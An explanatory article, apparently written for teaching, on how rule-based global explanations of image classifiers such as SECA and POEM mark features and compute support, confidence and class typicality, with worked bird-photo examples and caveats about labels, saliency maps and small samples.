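# Scoring rule-based explanations of classifiers: support, precision and class typicality

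## Rules about images and the counts behind every score

A rule-based explanation describes how an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes, behaves over many pictures. It consists of short rules such as "if cactus, then gila woodpecker", each linking one or more features to a class that the classifier predicts. A feature is something visible that a person can name, like a cactus, the colour red or long hair. The methods that produce the rules also score them, so that whoever checks the classifier can tell which rules to examine more closely. The scores that recur are support, precision and class typicality.

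Most of the definitions come from two frameworks, SECA and POEM. Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) introduced SECA, in which people name what they see in the influential parts of each picture, in *What do You Mean?*. Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava demonstrated POEM, which uses software for the naming, in a short paper called *POEM* (2022) and described it more fully in a longer paper of the same name (2023). Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) tried the scores on people in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*. They gave 18 machine-learning practitioners a faulty classifier of ten bird species and asked whether it was fit for release. The cactus example comes from this study, where the researchers had chosen the training pictures so that every gila woodpecker, and no other bird, appeared with a cactus.

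### Predicted class and true label

A classifier picks one label from a fixed list. SECA and POEM both explain convolutional neural networks, layered networks whose filters respond to shapes and textures. Such a network computes a value for every class and predicts the class with the highest value. For one photograph in the bird study, it computed 0.92 for pine grosbeak, 0.03 for American goldfinch and at most 0.03 for each of the other eight species. The predicted class is therefore pine grosbeak, but the true label, the class that the dataset assigns to the photograph, is American goldfinch. A rule uses only the predicted class, so a prediction at 0.92 counts the same as one at 0.40.

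A multimodal language model takes a picture and a question and returns free text, which someone must convert into a class, so the predicted class depends partly on the conversion method. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tried several methods on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They gave the open model LLaVA-OneVision all 1,000 class names and told it to choose one, but it often answered with a name that was not on the list. Accuracy was 43.4% when they counted such answers as errors and 52.7% when they replaced each one with the listed name closest in meaning. For GPT-4o, the same replacement added one percentage point.

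An image's "true" label can be wrong or incomplete. In ImageNet, the label usually comes from the search query used to find the image. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set, which researchers use for testing, and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. A third of the images had several valid labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. One image labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Another, labelled "computer mouse", also shows a desk and a keyboard, but a classifier that answers "desk" is marked wrong. The problem is worse among images that researchers collect for their difficulty. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) puts the share of wrong labels in the ImageNet-Hard benchmark at 36%, and at 44% after a correction.

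A prediction is "right" if it matches the image's true label and "wrong" if it doesn't, so replacing the labels can change how the same predictions are marked. When Kisel and colleagues replaced the labels for 625 ImageNet classes, PaliGemma 2's accuracy rose from 37.1% to 47.9%, while that of EVA-02, the strongest of the conventionally trained classifiers, fell by 0.1 points. Some of the rise comes from the new scheme accepting any one of several valid labels. Still, problems with the labels affect any score that depends on correct predictions.

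### From one prediction to general behaviour

A local explanation describes a single prediction. It is typically a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the result. In a photograph of a bird standing on a cactus, for example, these might be the cactus pixels. A global explanation describes the model's general behaviour, for instance that cactus pixels mattered in 80% of the images the model classified as gila woodpecker.

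People who debug classifiers move between local and global explanations. In interviews that Balayn and colleagues held before the bird study, practitioners formed a hunch from one image and then tested it on others, often on an intermediate set such as two easily confused classes or only the errors. The researchers therefore treat local and global as the ends of a scale. Testing a hunch this way is tiring with saliency maps alone. Each map shows where the influential pixels lie but not what they depict, so the person has to name what is there, remember it and compare it with later maps.

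SECA and POEM write the names down instead, in a table with one row per image. Each feature has a column that holds a 1 if the method marked the feature as used for that image (recorded it as something the model drew on, which is more than its being visible) and a 0 otherwise. One more column holds the predicted class. To judge whether predictions are right, the table also needs the true label. Four rows might look like this:

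| Image | Cactus | Red | Predicted class | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | gila woodpecker | gila woodpecker |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | pine grosbeak | gila woodpecker |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | gila woodpecker | pine grosbeak |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | pine grosbeak | pine grosbeak |

Dadvar and colleagues (2023) point out that a single row is already a rough local explanation, and that patterns over many rows are a global one. SECA's table also has columns for combinations, so "short black hair" has its own column as well as those for "hair", "short" and "black". This lets a person test whether an ambulance classifier depends on crosses, on the colour orange, or specifically on orange crosses.

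The table is crude because each entry is either 0 or 1. A 0 under "cactus" can mean that the picture has no cactus or that the method did not mark the cactus in it. A feature gets the same 1 whether it dominated the prediction or barely passed the method's threshold. Both research groups considered weighted entries but settled for 0 and 1, which has the advantage that every later step is just counting.

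### Where scored rules come from

This way of counting is older than these classifiers and was developed to analyse shop purchases. By the early 1990s, bar codes had made it practical to store what each customer bought on each visit. *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases* (Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami, 1993) proposed searching these records for statements such as "90% of the purchases that include bread and butter also include milk". This search is called association rule mining. It uses a table with one row per purchase and one column per item, with a 1 wherever the customer bought the item.

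A rule in this scheme has a set of items on the left and a single further item on the right. Agrawal and colleagues gave it two numbers and warned against confusing them. Confidence is the share of baskets with the left-hand items that also contain the right-hand one, and it measures the strength of the rule. Support is the share of all baskets that contain everything the rule mentions, and it indicates whether the rule rests on enough cases to be worth anyone's time. (POEM and the bird study count support on the left-hand side alone.)

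The shopkeeper's queries also work for images, almost unchanged. A manager who wants to sell more Diet Coke asks for all rules with Diet Coke on the right, and one who is thinking of dropping bagels asks for all rules with bagels on the left. Similarly, someone checking a bird classifier can ask for every rule that ends in "gila woodpecker" or begins with "cactus".

Association rules moved from market baskets to images in a few steps. Brin, Motwani and Silverstein (1997), in *Beyond Market Baskets*, observed that a basket can be any collection of items, such as the words in a document or the yes-or-no answers in a census return. Liu, Hsu and Ma (1998), in *Integrating Classification and Association Rule Mining*, worked on ordinary tables of cases and allowed only a class on the right-hand side of a rule. Their worked example needs only three counts: ten cases, three that meet the condition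 on the left, and two of those three that belong to the class. SECA then applied Apriori, a standard algorithm for association rules, with features on the left and predicted classes on the right. POEM finds its rules by other methods, including decision trees, but also reports support and confidence. The form is still in use in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025), which gives its global explanations as propositional rules.

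Liu and colleagues used rules to build a classifier, and their class column held the known class of each case. In SECA and POEM, the classifier already exists and the column holds its predictions, including its mistakes. The rule "If cactus, then gila woodpecker" therefore describes the model, and it can hold for nearly every image in the table and still be useless for studying birds.

Brin and colleagues call the arrow usually written between the two sides of a rule "a bit misleading", because it stands for an estimated conditional probability and not a real implication. In their example, a grocery has 100 baskets, of which 90 contain coffee, 25 contain tea and 20 contain both. The rule "if tea, then coffee" holds for 80 per cent of the baskets with tea, but 90 per cent of all baskets contain coffee. Tea buyers are therefore *less* likely to buy coffee than customers in general, although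 the rule suggests the opposite.

The 90% is the base rate, the share of all cases that have the outcome. For a classifier, the base rate of a class is the share of all images that the classifier assigns to it. A percentage attached to a rule means little until the reader knows the base rate of the class on the rule's right-hand side.

### Four hundred birds

An invented set of 400 bird photographs illustrates all the counts. The explanation method has marked cactus as used in 100 of them. Every species other than the gila woodpecker counts as one class.

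| Cactus | Predicted class | Images | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marked as used | gila woodpecker | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| marked as used | another class | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| not marked | gila woodpecker | 40 | 34 | 6 |
| not marked | another class | 260 | 248 | 12 |
| all images | | 400 | 368 | 32 |

The classifier is right on 368 images, an overall accuracy of 92%. It predicts gila woodpecker for 120, so the base rate of that prediction is 30%. The true labels give a slightly different figure. With only two classes, every wrong "another class" must be a gila woodpecker, and that makes 72 + 34 + 6 + 12 = 124 real ones, or 31%. (Lumping the other species together also flatters the classifier, since a goldfinch that it takes for a grosbeak passes as right.)

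POEM's interface sorts the images behind a rule into groups that users can open and browse. For "if cactus, then gila woodpecker", the 80 images in the first line of the table are what Dadvar and colleagues call matching images, and the 20 in the second line are non-matching. The 8 errors among the 80 are the wrongly predicted images. Those 8 are worth checking because some may be mislabeled gila woodpeckers.

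For the cactus rule, support measures how often the model uses the cactus. Precision measures how often the model's predictions are right when it uses the cactus. Class typicality measures how strongly the cactus is associated with one predicted class and not with the others.

All three are counts over a set of images that somebody chooses. The interface in the bird study let practitioners recompute the scores over the whole dataset, over only the right or only the wrong predictions, or over a few classes. In the invented example, cactus is marked in 100 of the full 400 images and in 14 of the 32 errors, with no change to the model. When people do the naming, the effort involved also limits the set. In the main SECA experiments, annotators worked through 300 images per task.

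Sampling also fixes the base rates. For the bird study, Balayn and colleagues drew equal numbers of test images from the ten species, and POEM's demonstration used a dataset with 5,000 pictures each of bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms. Balance makes classes easy to compare, but the share of gila woodpeckers in the table doesn't reflect how often a birdwatcher sees one. A classifier used in a region with few woodpeckers, or few cacti, will produce a different table.

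## How a feature comes to be marked as used

In the invented set of 400 birds, the explanation method marked cactus as used in 100 photographs, and every score starts from such marks. A mark could mean any of three things. The photograph may simply contain a cactus. The cactus may lie where the pixels were influential by some measurement of the network. Or the cactus may have changed the prediction, so that the classifier would have given a different answer if only the cactus had been painted out.

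A cactus in the corner of a bird photograph may have no influence on the classifier's prediction. Even if the measurement highlights the cactus, the bird alone might have produced the same prediction. An object detector or a dataset with labelled objects records only which objects are present. SECA and POEM try to record both presence and measured influence, but neither removes the cactus and runs the classifier again, so a 1 in their tables does not mean that the cactus changed the prediction.

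### Saliency maps and SmoothGrad

SECA takes a random sample of images and computes a saliency map for each. The simplest kind of map rests on a narrow question: if one pixel changed very slightly, how much would the value of the predicted class change? Write S(x) for the value that the network computes for that class on image x. The map is the gradient of that value with respect to the pixels:

M(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x

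Soilis (2020), in *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)*, the master's thesis behind SECA, describes the main weakness of these plain gradient maps, which is noise. Bright specks appear all over the image, including on irrelevant parts. SmoothGrad, a method by Smilkov and colleagues, reduces the noise by averaging. It makes n copies of the image, adds different random noise to each copy, computes a gradient map for every copy and takes the mean:

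M̂(x) = (1/n) · [M(x + ε₁) + … + M(x + εₙ)]

Each ε is noise drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². Averaging over the noisy copies mostly removes sensitivity that appears in only some of them, leaving the sensitivity that persists across copies. Balayn and colleagues used ten copies per image.

Soilis chose this method over its many rivals because he wanted maps that depend on what the network has learned, and he relied on two earlier sets of tests. Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's parameters, or the labels it was trained on, and checked whether the map changed. If it stays the same, it can't be describing what the network learned. Kindermans and colleagues shifted all the images by a constant and checked whether networks that process them identically still get identical maps. Plain gradients passed both sets of tests, and SmoothGrad behaves like the method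 it averages. Soilis also added a square or a line to the pictures of women for a gender classifier, or turned those pictures grey. Gradient maps seemed to pick up these differences more reliably than the two alternatives he tried.

Later authors judge saliency maps more harshly, though partly on the same evidence. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, cite Adebayo and colleagues as finding that saliency maps are independent of both the model and the data. That is much broader than Soilis's conclusion, in which plain gradients pass. Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, also cite earlier studies when they call several popular kinds of map fragile and prone to confirmation bias. These papers give reason to distrust saliency maps in general, but less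 reason to distrust the kind that SECA uses.

Passing such tests shows only that the map depends on the network, not whether each highlighted pixel matters. A gradient also describes the effect of tiny changes, while people usually want to know about large ones. Once the value for gila woodpecker has levelled off near its maximum, changing one cactus pixel will barely affect it, even if removing the whole cactus would make it fall sharply.

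### From highlighted pixels to names

When a saliency map highlights a bird's red crest, the classifier may be responding to the colour, shape or texture of the feathers. The map looks the same in each case, and in SECA people decide which features to record.

Annotators see the original image and a copy overlaid with the saliency map as a half-transparent heatmap. They need the original because the heatmap hides the real colours. They draw a box around each recognisable highlighted area, name the object in one word and list its attributes, so a highlighted blue cross on an ambulance becomes the object "cross" with the attribute "blue". Soilis hid the predicted class and the classifier's confidence from annotators, because an annotator who knows that the prediction was "ambulance" will tend to find ambulance parts.

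Balayn and colleagues decided against using software for this work. They tried a segmentation program, which divides an image into regions and names them, but it outlined a whole ambulance and labelled it "bus", and it outlined pedestrians as single silhouettes. A classifier probably uses smaller features, such as stripes, a flashing light or the length of someone's hair.

Because annotators choose their own words, the same thing gets several names. SECA corrects the spelling, then turns each word into a list of numbers (a word embedding), with similar numbers for words with similar meanings. A clustering algorithm groups the words, and the word nearest the middle of each group becomes the name for the whole group. This correctly merges "belly" with "stomach". But the embeddings ignore context, so the algorithm grouped the antenna of a lobster with words for network equipment. It also merged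 "hand", "fingers" and "thumb" into one feature, which loses information if the classifier responds only to thumbs.

SECA then gives an image a 1 for every name that annotators attached to any of its highlighted areas. Balayn and colleagues expect naming errors to do little harm, because SECA later keeps only features with a statistically significant association with the predicted classes. That should remove scattered errors but not consistent ones, since a feature that always carries the same wrong name will pass the test under that name.

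An experiment in the SECA paper shows how a feature can be marked as used because it appears alongside features the classifier does use. The researchers planted dates, times and city names in photographs of pedestrians, in different combinations for women and men, and trained a gender classifier on the result. SECA recovered the planted text. It also returned "coat", with a Cramér's V of 0.19 (SECA uses this measure of association, which ranges from 0 to 1, for class typicality). Coats appeared right beside the planted text, in 13% of the female images and 2% of the male ones.

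Probably, the coat was marked because the highlighted area spilled over onto it from the text, and the association was then significant because the number of coats was unequal. Balayn and colleagues allow that the network may instead use such weak features, but rarely. The table doesn't show which explanation is correct. All the doubtful features in these experiments had a Cramér's V below 0.2, so the researchers use that value as a cut-off. This rule is sensible, but it also excludes any feature the network uses in only a few images.

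The opposite error, failing to name a highlighted area, can't be detected in the data, because the area gets a 0 just as if the network had ignored it. Few of SECA's crowd workers covered all the highlighted areas. People miss features even when they are given a list. In an online experiment reported in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), participants ticked off which features an image contained. They found 71.7% of those present when the list had 8 entries and 56.8% when it had 32.

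### How many images, how much detail, and who does the naming

Annotation costs money, so Balayn and colleagues tested how much of it SECA needs. They used classifiers for three tasks: women versus men, ambulances versus moving vans, and a "fish" task with tench, great white sharks and lobsters.

To test how many images SECA needs, they annotated 800 per task and set 400 aside as a reference. They drew smaller sets from the other 400, starting at 20 images, and compared the features SECA returned with those from the reference, repeating this ten times. With 100 images, SECA found the features whose Cramér's V was above 0.4. With 200 it found at least 90% of those above 0.2, and with 300 nearly all of them. The average error in Cramér's V fell from 0.2 with 20 images to 0.026 with 300. Of the features SECA returned, 7% were missing from the reference at 200 images and 10% at 300, and most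 of these had values below 0.2.

These are good results for such small samples, but the reference is also SECA's output, so the test shows only that 300 images give about the same answer as 400 others. If the saliency maps highlight coats by mistake, they will do so in both sets, and the agreement will still be high. The tasks also had only two or three classes, and the researchers expect tasks with many more classes to need more images.

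The vocabulary's level of detail changes what a reader can conclude. On the fish task, the coarsest vocabulary used one name for all parts of an animal and "background" for everything else. For a network fine-tuned on these three classes, "lobster", "tench" and "shark" ranked highest. The background also mattered, but this vocabulary was too coarse to show which part of it did. A medium vocabulary split the background into categories such as water and food, and the finest one separated details such as the face and shirt of the angler holding a tench.

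Finer names can mislead in their own way. In the medium vocabulary, each part of the shark had a Cramér's V of about 0.65 or lower, below the background features. When Balayn and colleagues merged the parts into one shark feature, its value rose to 0.83, above the background at 0.74. The classifier was the same in both cases. Someone who read only the split version might conclude that it cares more about the sea than about the shark. (Finer distinctions between colours made no real difference, perhaps because people name only a few colours easily.)

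The third test compared workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with the researchers themselves, who served as trained annotators. Three workers annotated each batch of ten images, and a batch took 28 minutes on average. The next table gives the agreement on the fish task. The researchers coarsened only their own names, not the workers'.

| Detail of the trained annotators' names | Share of crowd features that matched | Share of trained annotators' features that the crowd found | Average error in Cramér's V |
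|---|---|---|---|
| finest | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| medium | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| coarsest | 0.57 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

About half of the crowd's features had no match at the finest level. Balayn and colleagues blame most of this on vocabulary. They had written "shellfish" and "sauce", but workers wrote "oyster", "shrimp", "soup" and "liquid", and the automatic matching failed to link the terms. Some workers were more precise than the researchers and distinguished dorsal from caudal fins. The crowd also found the main background features, such as water around sharks and plates under lobsters, and missed only small things like corn and lemon.

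The crowd is good enough to discover that a classifier uses the background, but the scores are less reliable. Their average error of 0.18 is almost as large as the 0.2 cut-off that separates features worth reporting from noise. Even if the error comes only from wording, it still affects the table, because a feature whose marks are spread over four names has four weak columns instead of one strong one.

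### POEM's three conditions

POEM replaces the annotators with a segmentation model, UPerNet. The model was trained on Broden, a collection of images with labels for almost 1,200 objects, parts, materials, colours and other features. Dadvar and colleagues run it on the same images they use to explain the classifier.

Before explaining single predictions, POEM names the filters in the network's last convolutional layer. For each filter, it finds the places where the output is in the top 1% of that filter's values over all images. It then compares these places with the outlines of every named feature, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. POEM names the filter after the feature with the largest ratio, provided that ratio is at least 0.04. This threshold is low enough that a filter can be named "sofa" when its strongest responses and the sofas share only 4% of their combined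 area.

An image then gets a 1 for "sofa" if it meets three conditions:

- The segmentation model finds a sofa in the image.
- A filter named "sofa" contributed to the prediction.
- At least 50% of that filter's high-importance area lies on the sofa.

The 50% is a share of the filter's area, not the sofa's, so a filter that concentrates on one cushion qualifies, while one that spreads evenly over sofa, carpet and wall does not. Dadvar and colleagues found that stricter thresholds rejected too much, because a filter's map is much coarser than the image and stretching it to full size blurs the edges.

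The two versions of POEM differ on what "contributed" means. In the 2022 version, a filter contributed if it was highly activated, meaning its output was unusually strong somewhere in the image. Dadvar and colleagues claimed at the time that their rules avoid a "data correlation trap" because POEM checks both that the feature is present and that the filters respond to it. Activation alone does not fully support this claim, because a filter can respond strongly to a sofa while the next layer gives that response no weight for the predicted class. The 2023 paper makes the same criticism of earlier systems, noting that high activation does not guarantee that a filter played a significant role in the prediction.

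The 2023 version therefore multiplies each activation by a gradient, which measures how much the value of the predicted class would change if that activation changed slightly. A filter with activation 2 and gradient 0.5 scores 1 at that spot, but it scores 0 if the gradient is 0. POEM sets negative products to zero and treats only the values above the 95th percentile of all filters for that image as high-importance.

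This is a clear improvement, but it has some side effects. It discards evidence against the predicted class, so a sofa that nearly stopped the network from answering "bedroom" is not marked as used. The threshold is relative to each image, so some filter responses will usually count as important even when all of them are weak. Because the gradients are computed for the predicted class, the marks also depend on the prediction, which matters when interpreting a rule's confidence.

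POEM also drops from its table any feature marked in fewer than 1% of the images, and the 2023 version keeps only the ten features that carry the most information about the predicted class. This pruning can remove a feature that the network uses often, if it uses the feature equally for bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms.

### How much better POEM's marks are

Dadvar and colleagues compared POEM with CNN2DT, an earlier system, which they rebuilt because they could not get its code. CNN2DT uses a separate collection of labelled images to name filters and marks a feature as used whenever the matching filter is highly activated. The comparison covered two networks from the 2010s, one that sorts rooms into three classes and one that distinguishes coffee shops from restaurants.

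| Measure | Rooms, CNN2DT | Rooms, POEM | Coffee shops, CNN2DT | Coffee shops, POEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of features present in at least one image marked with them | 0.63 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| Average share of the high-importance area that lies on the feature | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

The second line shows a six- to tenfold gain, but both measures largely repeat POEM's own conditions for marking a feature. POEM never marks a feature that its segmentation model hasn't found in the image, so it always scores 1.0 on the first line. It also rejects any mark with less than 50% overlap, so its average on the second line cannot fall below 0.5. The numbers do show how often CNN2DT's marks break rules that most people would want a mark to obey.

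The example images are more persuasive. CNN2DT marked "bus" as used in pictures of rooms with no bus, and "toilet" in pictures of coffee shops. In some of the coffee shop pictures, the highlighted object was a coffee cup, which looks a little like a toilet bowl with water in it. The filter had responded to something in the picture, but the name was wrong.

POEM can still misname filters because it gives each filter exactly one name. Dadvar and colleagues acknowledge that some filters may respond to several features and that several filters may encode one feature jointly. Suppose a filter responds to both sofas and beds, and POEM names it "sofa". When a bed activates the filter, the conditions for "sofa" fail because the image has no sofa. This filter doesn't mark the bed either, so the table has a 0 for the bed even though the network used it. Finding such cases would require masking the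 bed and checking whether the prediction changes, a kind of test that Dadvar and colleagues leave to future work.

### Where the names come from

CNN2DT's buses and toilets came from its outside collection of labelled images, called a probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how much an explanation depends on the choice of probe dataset. They explained one network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, first with images from ADE20k and then with images from Pascal, both of which are parts of Broden.

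The explanations often had little in common. The researchers named 123 units in the network using both collections, and 60 received very different names. One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The researchers also fitted a simple model that predicts the network's answers from the features in each image. The top features for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Another method represents each feature as a direction inside the network. The two collections gave nearly unrelated directions for the same feature, with an average cosine similarity of 0.078 (1 would mean identical).

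Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is how often objects appear in the probe images. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, and the Pascal explanation of corn fields includes "dog". They recommend using probe images that resemble the network's training images. SECA and POEM roughly do this by explaining the classifier on images from its own task.

The vocabulary is still limited, because UPerNet can only assign names it has learned. In POEM, a feature outside its list never gets a column. Dadvar and colleagues suggest retraining the segmentation model for specialised fields such as medical imaging, which would need a new set of labelled images. The main benefit of SECA's annotators is that they can write any word they like.

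Ramaswamy and colleagues raise a second problem that concerns the features themselves. To explain "bedroom" by "bed" is to assume that the network first recognises the bed and then infers the room. If beds are harder to recognise than bedrooms, that story looks doubtful. To check, they trained simple predictors for each feature on top of a standard network's internal values and compared them with the scene classifier's performance on its own classes. Their measure, normalised average precision, rates how well a predictor ranks the right images above the others and adjusts for how common each feature is. (It has nothing to do with the precision of a rule.)

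The median was 7.6% for Broden's features and 37.5% for the scene classes. For a dataset of bird species, it was 2.3% for the features and 65.9% for the species. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than every feature in its explanation: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

The comparison isn't quite even, since a whole network was trained to recognise the classes, but only a simple predictor on top of a network was trained to recognise the features. A network might also respond to part of a bathtub without being able to tell bathtubs from everything else. Still, the result counts against a literal reading of "if bathtub, then bathroom". The network may recognise the room from tiles, light and layout, and the bathtub may appear in the explanation only because bathrooms usually have one. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat ease of learning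 as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. They did not test SECA or POEM, but they did test Network Dissection, which POEM uses to name filters.

### Newer ways of marking features

The 2021 argument that software outlines objects too coarsely has since weakened. Grobrügge and colleagues use the Segment Anything Model, which outlines many kinds of objects and parts without task-specific training. They take its finest division of each image, drop regions that cover less than 1% of the image and group the rest by how the classifier represents them internally. The groups are unnamed, so a person still has to look at example regions from each one and decide what they have in common.

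Their method also separates a feature's presence from its influence, which a table of 0s and 1s can't do. It gives each feature one number for how strongly it appears in a region and another for how much it adds to or subtracts from the class's value. These contributions, plus a remainder for whatever the features leave out, add up exactly to that value. The contributions divide up a single prediction, but they don't show what the classifier would have predicted without a given feature.

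Bianchi and colleagues choose regions by the network's activations, reasoning that areas the network does not use should not produce features. This is close to POEM's 2022 condition and has the same weakness. They compensate for it later by using a gradient-based method to estimate how much each feature contributed.

A multimodal language model could, in principle, supply the names that SECA gets from paid annotators. The nearest evidence comes from models that explain their own answers. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) gave four multimodal models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaMA 4 Scout, a few labelled pictures and asked them to classify a new one. In some runs the models only gave an answer, and in others they also had to justify it, in forms ranging from a short explanation, through lists of visible features and if-then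 rules, to statements in formal logic. Accuracy fell steadily from 93.8% to 90.1% as the required form became stricter.

This is only weak evidence of how well the same models would name the highlighted patches in another classifier's images, where they wouldn't have to make a prediction themselves. But it does show a risk in using them for that task. The researchers told the models to cite only visible evidence, and a separate language model rated whether each claim was visible in the picture. An explanation that mentions a cactus passes that check whenever the photograph contains a cactus, even if the cactus had no effect on the answer.

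## Support: the share of images in which a feature is used

Support is the number of images in which the explanation method marked a feature as used, divided by the number of all images. Class support is the same share among the images that received one particular predicted class. Let N be the number of images, n(f) the number with a mark for feature f, n(c) the number that the classifier assigns to class c, and n(f, c) the number that meet both conditions. Then:

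support(f) = n(f) / N

class support(f, c) = n(f, c) / n(c)

In the invented set of 400 bird photographs, the method marked cactus in 100, so the support of cactus is 100/400 = 25%. The classifier predicted gila woodpecker for 120 photographs, and the method marked cactus in 80 of them, so the class support of cactus for gila woodpecker is 80/120 = 67%. Among the 280 photographs with any other prediction, the method marked cactus in 20, which is 20/280 = 7%.

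### "Used" and "contain"

The practitioners in the bird study saw each score displayed as a bar with a short definition beside it. Balayn and colleagues defined the overall score as the percentage of images in which the model used the feature. If the model used the cactus in 20 of 100 images, the overall score is 20%. They defined the class score as the percentage of images that "contain" the feature, among all images with the predicted class. If 20 of 100 images predicted as gila woodpecker have a cactus, the class score is 20%.

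The change of verb matters because a photograph can contain a cactus that has no mark. In the invented set, 40 of the 120 woodpecker predictions have no cactus mark. Suppose that 30 of those photographs still show a cactus in the background. Class support is then 67% if we count marks, but 92% (110/120) if we count visible cacti. SECA computed the bird study's scores from a table that holds only what annotators named in the highlighted areas, so both scores almost certainly count marks. A practitioner who takes "contain" literally would wrongly conclude that a third of the woodpecker predictions came from pictures without a cactus, and would be falsely reassured about the classifier.

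### Which way the arrow points

The definitions also attach the class score to an arrow, "cactus → gila woodpecker". The class score is the share of gila woodpecker predictions with a cactus, which is 67%. Most people read an arrow from left to right, so they may take the score to be the share of images with a cactus that the classifier predicts as gila woodpecker. That share is the rule's confidence, 80/100 = 80%.

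Both fractions have the same 80 images on top and differ only in what they divide by. Dividing one by the other gives

class support / confidence = n(f) / n(c)

so the two agree only if the method marks the feature exactly as often as the classifier predicts the class. Here they are fairly close because 100 and 120 are close. They can also be very far apart. If the method marked "wing" in all 400 photographs, the class support of wing for gila woodpecker would be 100%, and the confidence would be 30%, which is just the base rate of that prediction. Someone who saw 100% beside "wing → gila woodpecker" and read it from left to right would believe that the classifier calls every bird with a wing a gila woodpecker.

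The arrow is misleading, but the score itself is a reasonable choice. In the interviews before the study, some practitioners asked for exactly this kind of summary, such as the share of woodpecker predictions in which the model used a cactus feature.

The interface did offer both directions on a separate query page, where a user could type in a feature and get a table with one cell for each pair of true label and predicted class. Each cell showed the percentage of its images that have the feature and the percentage of all images with the feature that fall into the cell. Adding up the second percentage over all cells with the same predicted class gives the confidence. Of the images with the cactus feature, 72% are woodpeckers that the classifier recognised and 8% are other birds that it mistook for woodpeckers, so the confidence is 80%. But only half of the participants used the query page.

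### The condition alone, or the whole rule

In the original scheme for shop purchases, support is the share of cases that contain both the "if" part and the "then" part of a rule. The support of "if cactus, then gila woodpecker" is therefore 80/400 = 20%, not 25%. The textbook chapter *Association Analysis* points out that reversing a rule doesn't change its support, since "if gila woodpecker, then cactus" mentions the same two things.

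The support of the whole rule is the support of the condition times the confidence, 25% × 80% = 20%. It is also the base rate of the class times the class support, 30% × 67% = 20%. The support of the whole rule therefore cannot exceed the base rate of the class, although the support of the condition can. If a tool reports support without defining it, a value above the base rate is not the support of the whole rule.

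POEM calculates support by counting the images that meet a rule's condition, regardless of what the model predicts. (The 2023 paper uses "support" for a number of images in one place and for a fraction in another.) But in the 2022 paper, Dadvar and colleagues go beyond this count when they explain the rule "if bed, then bedroom", which has a support of 19%. They write that in 19% of the images the presence of a bed "results in the model predicting a bedroom".

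That sentence has two problems. The 19% covers all images with a bed mark, including the few that the network did not call bedrooms. This hardly matters for the bed rule, which has 99% confidence, but it would matter more for the paper's rule about tiles, where the network predicted something other than kitchen for 14% of the marked images. The larger problem is that "results in" implies the bed causes the prediction, but nobody removed the beds to see whether the predictions changed. The 19% is only the share of images with a bed mark, most of which the network also called bedrooms.

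POEM doesn't report class support, but its published numbers allow a rough estimate. If the network predicted "bedroom" for about a third of the images, as the balanced dataset suggests, then the class support of bed is about 19% × 99% ÷ 33%, or 56%. So nearly half of the bedroom predictions had no bed mark, despite the rule's 99% precision. Either the network used other features to classify those images, or the method failed to mark the bed.

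### A feature in four images

A feature with high support could affect many predictions. If the cactus is marked in a quarter of all photographs, it is worth investigating before a feature marked in 1%. When support is low, the other scores are based on few images and may be unreliable. Features with low support misled some practitioners in the bird study. In Anchors, a method that explains single predictions with rules, a measure similar to support is called "coverage".

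Suppose the method marked a bird feeder in 4 of the 400 photographs and the classifier predicted gila woodpecker for all four. The support is 1% and the confidence of "if feeder, then gila woodpecker" is 100%, higher than the 80% of the cactus rule. But four images say little about what would happen with the next hundred feeders. A Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate an unknown proportion from a small sample, makes this precise. When all n cases agree, the interval runs up to 100% from a lower limit of

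n / (n + z²)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With n = 4, the lower limit is 4 / (4 + 3.84) = 51%. The data are therefore compatible with a classifier that predicts gila woodpecker for only about half of all photographs with a feeder mark. For the cactus rule, the full Wilson formula gives a range from 71% to 87%. The two ranges overlap, so there is no good reason to rank the feeder rule first.

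Even 51% is well above the base rate of 30%, which suggests the feeder has some connection with the prediction. That would be decent evidence if someone had picked the feeder in advance, but people usually search a whole table for striking rules. SECA's table for telling women from men had 78 features and only 300 images. With two classes of equal size, a feature that is unrelated to the predictions and appears in four images has about a one in eight chance of appearing in only one class. A table with a few dozen such features will contain several perfect rules by chance.

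The interval also assumes that the four photographs are independent. If they show the same feeder in the same garden, they are closer to one observation than to four.

### Where to set the minimum

The usual remedy is to discard anything below a minimum support. POEM, for example, uses a 1% cut-off for features, which it lowers to 0.5% if the 1% cut-off removes nothing. The user can then set a separate minimum for the rules.

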